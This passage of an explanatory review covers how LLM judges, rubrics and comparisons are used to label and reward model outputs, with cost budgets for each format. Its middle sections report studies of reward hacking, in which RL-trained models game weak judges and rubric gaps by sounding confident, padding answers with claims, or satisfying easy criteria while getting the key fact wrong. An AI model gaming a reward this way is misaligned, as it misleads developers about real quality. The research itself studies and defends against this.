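Scores that bunch together do more harm than scores that are all too high by the same amount. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI judges scored pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The same judges still picked winners when they compared the responses, but 13.6% of their verdicts went against their own majority over 50 attempts. Either the comparisons exaggerated trivial differences, or the scores were too close to the maximum to show real ones.

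Developers can recalibrate scores against examples that people have marked, or give the judge a better scale and reference answers. Anand replaced a generic 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1–10 scale and include reference answers for some questions. The share of score variation that came from differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%.

### Training a model against comparisons

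These weaknesses become more serious when a model trains on the labels, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the reward. Suppose judges pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss will then score the more confident answer about 0.4 higher. Sounding confident is easier to learn than being right more often, so the language model may learn to sound confident on every prompt, including the ones it gets wrong.

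According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Gao and colleagues measured this kind of over-optimisation in 2023. They trained against a learned reward model and used another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The second model's scores rose and then fell as training continued. Tripathi and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF can make models more persuasive without making them more correct.

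Style can affect evaluation in the same way. Tripathi and colleagues made responses from the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench sound more confident and had the judges reassess them. The models rose considerably when ranked by comparisons, but less when ranked by scores.

### Training a model against a rubric

A model trained on a rubric can earn points on easy criteria instead of meeting the one that matters most. Suppose a rubric for a question about a train's arrival time gives 5 points for the right time and 2 points each for repeating the departure time, stating the length of the journey and wishing the user well. A response with the wrong arrival time can earn 6 points, while one that gives only the correct time, "16:25", earns 5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping criteria so that a response gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

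In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) awarding the points. They then used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the results.

The weak judge became easier to exploit as training went on. On medical prompts, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly earned credit at first and 65% later. With the strong judge, they rejected 15% to 21% throughout. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion or never stated the required point. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

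A stronger judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. After training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

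The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to correctness checks and things it should avoid. Listing useful facts is easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or tedious. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

LLM judges gave the overall verdicts, and each model was trained only once. Still, a bias towards length can't explain the result, because the judges without the rubric preferred the shorter answers. Human experts did prefer Goel and colleagues' rubric-trained model, perhaps because its training limited length and penalised overlooked flaws.

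Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges sometimes still award points for content that has been deleted from a response, so it checks whether the credited content is there. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting stronger judges. They measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when shown the rubric, and the resemblance stopped growing at about the same time as the model stopped really improving.

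### Using human comparisons to repair a rubric

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a measuring instrument that developers should test and repair. The paper audits reusable rubrics, which apply the same criteria to many prompts. It checks how well the criteria are written, how consistently judges apply them, how well they predict human preferences and how easily a response can exploit them.

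In the last test, one model wrote responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. An LLM judge scored them, and another model, which didn't see the scores, decided which ones actually violated the purpose. The "fool rate" is the share of responses that scored at least 7 out of 10 and were judged to be violations. The table compares rubrics from three existing methods with the researchers' own, before and after each repair.

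| Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Fool rate | Human preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, criteria selected by preference | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, criteria rewritten | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

Judges agreed about equally well on the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics, but Inverse CAI was much easier to exploit. Judges using Auto-Rubric were fooled least often, but they also agreed least. A developer who checked only agreement could therefore pick a rubric that is easy to game.

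The original PReMISE rubrics came from human comparisons. A model listed the differences between chosen and rejected responses, and the researchers merged similar differences into about 20 criteria. Many criteria separated the responses without showing which one people preferred. For example, responses might differ in length in most pairs, while people prefer the longer one in only half of them. The first fix was to keep only the criteria on which the chosen response usually scored higher. This raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, about level with the other methods.

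For the second repair, the researchers showed a model cases where the criteria had failed, including bad responses that scored well, and had it rewrite the criteria. They accepted a new version only if it lowered the fool rate without making judges less consistent on a development set. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Without the consistency requirement, it fell to 29.9%, but alpha fell to 0.488.

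These fool rates are approximate, because when the verifying model labelled a response as an exploit, a majority of three human annotators agreed only 72.7% of the time. A stronger attacker might also succeed more often. Each repair helped mainly with the problem it targeted, since rewriting the criteria didn't improve the prediction of preferences.

Like other rubrics derived from comparisons, these can inherit the annotators' biases. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on the repaired rubrics, so we don't know whether the fool rate would stay lower under reinforcement learning.

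## What each kind of label costs

Most safeguards against misleading labels cost money. Running each comparison in both orders doubles the number of judgements, and writing a careful rubric takes an expert's time. A fair comparison of the formats has to include all of the costs.

### The parts of the bill

For N usable labels,

cost = F + N · r · (t_read + t_judge) · w / k

Here F is the cost of writing the instructions or criteria, and r is the number of judges who label each item. Each judge spends t_read on reading and t_judge on deciding, and earns w per unit of time. The developer keeps a share k of the labels.

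Suppose three people judge each pair of responses, and each needs 1.5 minutes to read and half a minute to decide. They earn $20 an hour, and the developer keeps 75% of the pairs. One judgement costs $0.67, but each pair kept costs $2.67, four times as much.

When responses are long, annotators spend most of their time reading, so another question about a response they have already read adds little time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed annotators on pairs of long responses to difficult questions. Choosing a response took 419 seconds, while choosing one and also marking the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, or 9% more. Annotators in the robot study described earlier also worked faster per label for the same reason.

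Discarding labels can more than double the cost of each usable one. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" was singular or plural, at $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers used only some of the workers' answers but had to pay everyone, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost more per example, at $68.75 per 100, but less per usable example. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each usable preference label took roughly four to seven judgements because of repeated judgements and discarded pairs.

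### How many judgements each format needs

The number of judgements depends on the number of responses to a prompt, n, and the number of criteria, m. Ten is a realistic value for m, since the two rubric sets Rezaei and colleagues trained on averaged 10.4 and 18.0 criteria per prompt.

| Format | Judgements | 4 responses, 3 criteria | 8 responses, 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | n | 4 | 8 |
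| Comparisons of all pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 |
| Ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Per-criterion verdicts | n · m | 12 | 80 |
| Per-criterion comparisons | m · n(n − 1)/2 | 18 | 280 |

In Walland and Benton's study of school essays, an examiner took about 31 minutes to rank a pack of ten. Comparing all 45 pairs at the examiners' usual speed would have taken about two and three-quarter hours, though it would also have given more information than the ranking.

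A person who has read a response can mark ten criteria in far less than ten times the time it takes to give one score, so per-criterion verdicts from people are less expensive than the table suggests. An LLM judge that checks each criterion in a separate call doesn't have this advantage.

### A budget for the lawyers

The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of about 4.7 minutes to score a document with a rubric and 1.9 minutes to compare two.

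| Documents | Pairs | All comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.8 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 11.5 minutes | 18.9 minutes |
| 6 | 15 | 28.8 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| 8 | 28 | 53.8 minutes | 37.8 minutes |
| 10 | 45 | 86.4 minutes | 47.3 minutes |

Comparisons take less than half as long as rubric scores for three documents, but the two methods take the same time at about six. Doubling the number of documents doubles the time for rubric scores and roughly quadruples the time for comparisons.

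This budget leaves out the time to write the rubric. It also adds up median times, which understates the total because a few very slow judgements add many hours without moving the median. The medians for all the judgements in the study add up to about 170 hours, but Yang and colleagues recorded 242 hours, even after excluding 56 judgement times of more than half an hour. The crossover would move if slow judgements were more common in one format than in the other.

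The comparisons may also have been quick because many lawyers skimmed. If careful reading doubled the time per comparison and left the rubric time unchanged, the two methods would take the same total time at somewhere between three and four documents.

Yang and colleagues value lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those from a data company and $1,000 an hour for those from large firms. At those rates, the time for one comparison is worth about $4 or $32, and the time for one rubric score about $10 or $79. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so these figures estimate what their time was worth, not what anyone paid.

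### Comparing each response with a few others

The number of comparisons grows so fast only because the judge compares every pair. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Introspective X Training* when labeling the quality of a large set of training examples. An LLM judge compared each example with only seven others, and a Bradley-Terry model used the results to estimate the quality of every example. Each comparison counts for two examples, so n examples need 3.5n comparisons. For 100,000 examples, that is 350,000 comparisons instead of about 5 billion.

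Seven comparisons per example were enough for a stable ranking. The researchers sorted the estimates into five grades and trained a model on the examples, each with its grade placed in front. The model averaged 46.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4 when the grades came from separate scores and 43.7 without grades. The format may not explain the 0.7-point gain over scores, because the judge had instructions to verify each answer when comparing, but to consider general qualities such as writing style when scoring.

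With this design, the lawyers' time would grow in proportion to the number of documents. But comparing each document with seven others would take 6.7 minutes per document, more than a rubric score takes. Comparisons take less time than rubric scores only if each document is compared with fewer than five others. A limit of seven comparisons per document saves no time in sets of eight or fewer, because every pair would still be compared.

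A developer can get more from each comparison by using earlier results to choose the next pair. A Swiss tournament, a system from chess, matches items with similar scores so far in each round. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items of known quality. Comparing all 4,950 pairs produced estimates that correlated at about 0.96 with the true values. A Swiss tournament that favoured the most uncertain pairs did slightly better with about a ninth of the comparisons. In a second experiment, they reported that it used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, so the saving may be closer to half.

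*SABER-Math* (2026) used a Swiss tournament to have a judge rank 150 search results per query. This took 1,500 comparisons instead of the 11,175 needed to compare every pair, and it put about 6% of pairs in the opposite order from the full ranking. The pairs can't be prepared in advance because each round depends on the results of the previous one. Waiting for those results is a bigger problem with human annotators than with an LLM judge.

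### Paying an LLM judge to reread

The developer pays to process the prompt and response again with each separate call to an LLM judge. Suppose the prompt and response total 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), and a rubric has ten criteria of 50 tokens each. Checking all ten criteria in one call takes 1,500 input tokens, while checking each in its own call takes 10,500 in total.

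Many providers offer prompt caching, which gives a discount on text at the start of a request if they have just processed it. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the ten calls cost as much as 2,400 ordinary tokens, or 1.6 times as much as the single call. To get the discount, the developer has to put the response before the criterion in each request.

Actual bills show a similar pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls to a judge called Luna cost $1.84, which was 1.82 times the $1.01 cost of whole-rubric calls. Without caching, they would have cost 2.36 times as much. For a DeepSeek judge at list prices, the ratios were 1.56 with caching and 1.83 without. Separate calls therefore cost much less than the number of requests suggests, and they may be worth paying for where joint calls make a judge drift towards "yes". Developers can also reduce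 costs by checking only the most informative criteria, as Yazdani and colleagues did with little loss.

Comparisons involve even more rereading, since comparing all 28 pairs of eight responses means processing 56 texts, while scoring the responses means processing eight. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, tested whether the extra processing improves reinforcement learning, using eight responses per prompt and three to five criteria. With the same method of calculating rewards, the trained model averaged 57.86 on four benchmarks when the judge scored each response separately, 62.23 when it compared each pair on all criteria in one call, and 63.02 when it made a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls for each criterion raised the number of calls per prompt from 28 to about 112.

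Quadrupling the calls added only 0.79 points, so most of the gain came from making any comparisons at all. The same Qwen model supplied the rewards and judged the benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases.

Tournaments need fewer calls than comparing every pair, but it isn't clear that they maintain quality. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) used 21 calls per prompt instead of 28, which cut training time by 23.5%, and reports scoring 6.03 points higher than with all pairs. But when Shen and colleagues tested the same method, it averaged 57.82, while another method based on pairwise comparisons reached 61.49. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response only with the best, median and worst so far, so sixteen responses need at most 45 comparisons instead of 120, and judging can begin before the slowest response is finished.

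### Published prices

Few developers publish what they pay for preference labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Its trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair.

Other kinds of annotation give an idea of the price gap between human and model labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a human label for hate speech in a TikTok comment cost $0.083 and a label from GPT-5.2 cost $0.001. The gap can be much smaller with an expensive model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), having three crowdworkers label an example cost about £0.41 (roughly $0.55). The paper estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $0.36 per example if it used 10,000 tokens, while a self-hosted model would cost at most $0.0025.

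Cheap labels can be poor value if they barely improve the model. When the Skywork developers added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their initial dataset, the reward model hardly improved. They report that human-checked pairs made up only a few percent of the final data but produced most of the improvement.

### When a rubric pays for itself

Writing a rubric costs the same however many responses the judge uses it on. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 rubrics, or 17.7 minutes per rubric, which comes to about $29.50 at $100 an hour. Legal rubrics can cost far more. For *LexRubric* (2026), three experts worked in turn on a reference answer and a rubric for each question, and each earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question. The total was about $177 per question, for an average of 19 criteria.

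A preference dataset often has just two responses per prompt, so a clinician's rubric would add almost $15 to the cost of each response, not counting the cost of judging with it. Reinforcement learning produces many more responses per prompt. Shen and colleagues' model wrote eight responses to each prompt in each of three passes, and the same rubric would cost $1.23 per response when spread over those 24. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) recommends having an expensive model write the rubrics once and a cheaper one do the judging, which has to happen at every training step.

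The cost of prompt-specific rubrics rises with the number of prompts. Having clinicians write rubrics for Shen and colleagues' 2,560 prompts would cost about $75,500. The same money would buy about 108,000 comparisons from ordinary annotators at the top of Skywork's price range. A reward model trained on those comparisons could grade responses to any new prompt, whereas each rubric is useful for only one prompt.

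Rubrics cost far less when a model writes them. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for the clinical cases at about $0.02 each, so 2,560 would cost around $50. *Case-Specific Rubrics* reports that these rubrics ranked systems about as well as the clinicians' rubrics did. Yang and colleagues point out that the evidence for model-written rubrics comes mostly from fields with unusually clear reference answers. Lawyers often disagree about the right answer, so model-written rubrics may be less useful in law.

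### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also save money by labelling only the most useful pairs, an approach called active learning. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer each prompt. Several small networks then predicted the quality of every response, and the spread of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty. The system used these predictions to choose two responses for the judge to label and retrained the networks after each batch.

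The best rules chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. One of them, DRTS, draws a quality score for each response from its range of predicted scores, then pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones. At Skywork's prices, the 60,000 pairs would cost $6,000–42,000, and the smaller set would cost $7,000 or less.

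The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full dataset. Older active-learning rules, designed to find the best response or reduce uncertainty, did worse than random choice for DPO. Several tended to pair two good responses, which gives DPO little to learn from. An LLM judge supplied all the labels, so the savings with human annotators are untested. Generating 30 responses per prompt also takes a lot of computing power, so the method makes sense mainly when labels are the expensive part.

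In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no such saving when all the responses came from the model in training. They chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large gap in DPO's implicit reward. This did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points with random pairs but hardly changed with selected ones.

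The two studies used different selection rules, but the pool of responses probably matters too. Thirty models of different sizes produce responses with large differences in quality that a rule can find, while responses from a single model are more alike. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so a better rule might still work.

### More judges or more items

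A developer with money left over can have a second judge label the same items or have the first judge label new ones. Anand worked out the best split for benchmarks that compare AI systems. Reliability has the same meaning here as for essay marks, but applies to the systems' average scores. With i questions and j judges, each used once,

reliability = S / (S + Q/i + J/j + E/(i · j))

S is the variance due to real differences between systems. Q measures how much the systems' order changes from question to question, J measures how much it changes from judge to judge, and E is the remaining variance. Increasing the number of questions, i, shrinks Q/i and E/(i · j) but does not change J/j, where j is the number of judges. With one judge, reliability therefore cannot exceed S/(S + J), however many questions the developer adds.

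On MT-Bench, with the benchmark's own scoring instructions, one judge needed 77 questions to reach a reliability of 0.75. Two judges needed 30 questions, or 60 judgements in total. With one judge, no number of questions was enough to reach 0.80.

With a generic 0–5 rubric, the best use of 120 judgements per system was 30 questions with four judges each, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 questions with ten judges each. Asking the same judge the same question again was never the best option. Repeats may also not produce new judgements. In Anand's first attempt, the service that passed requests to the models returned a stored copy of the earlier answer in 99.8% of cases.

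The second judge should be a different model, preferably from another company. Judges from different model families disagreed roughly twice as much as judges from the same family, and using the same model through another provider added almost no independent information.

Comparisons depended less on the choice of judge, so one judge could separate systems that were far apart. For systems of similar quality, adding a second judge again helped more than adding questions. With one judge and 500 questions, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 10.1 percentage points. Using 805 questions lowered it to 9.8, while adding a second judge at 500 questions lowered it to 7.5. These figures are based on only 11 systems.

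New items are more valuable in training data than in a benchmark, because each one can bring a new prompt for the reward model to learn from. But if a single judge labels them all, that judge's bias will still be present in every label.

Spending more on judgements also improves consistency more than it improves agreement with people. On a set of news summaries that experts had rated, Anand went from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles, or 45 times as many judgements. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.
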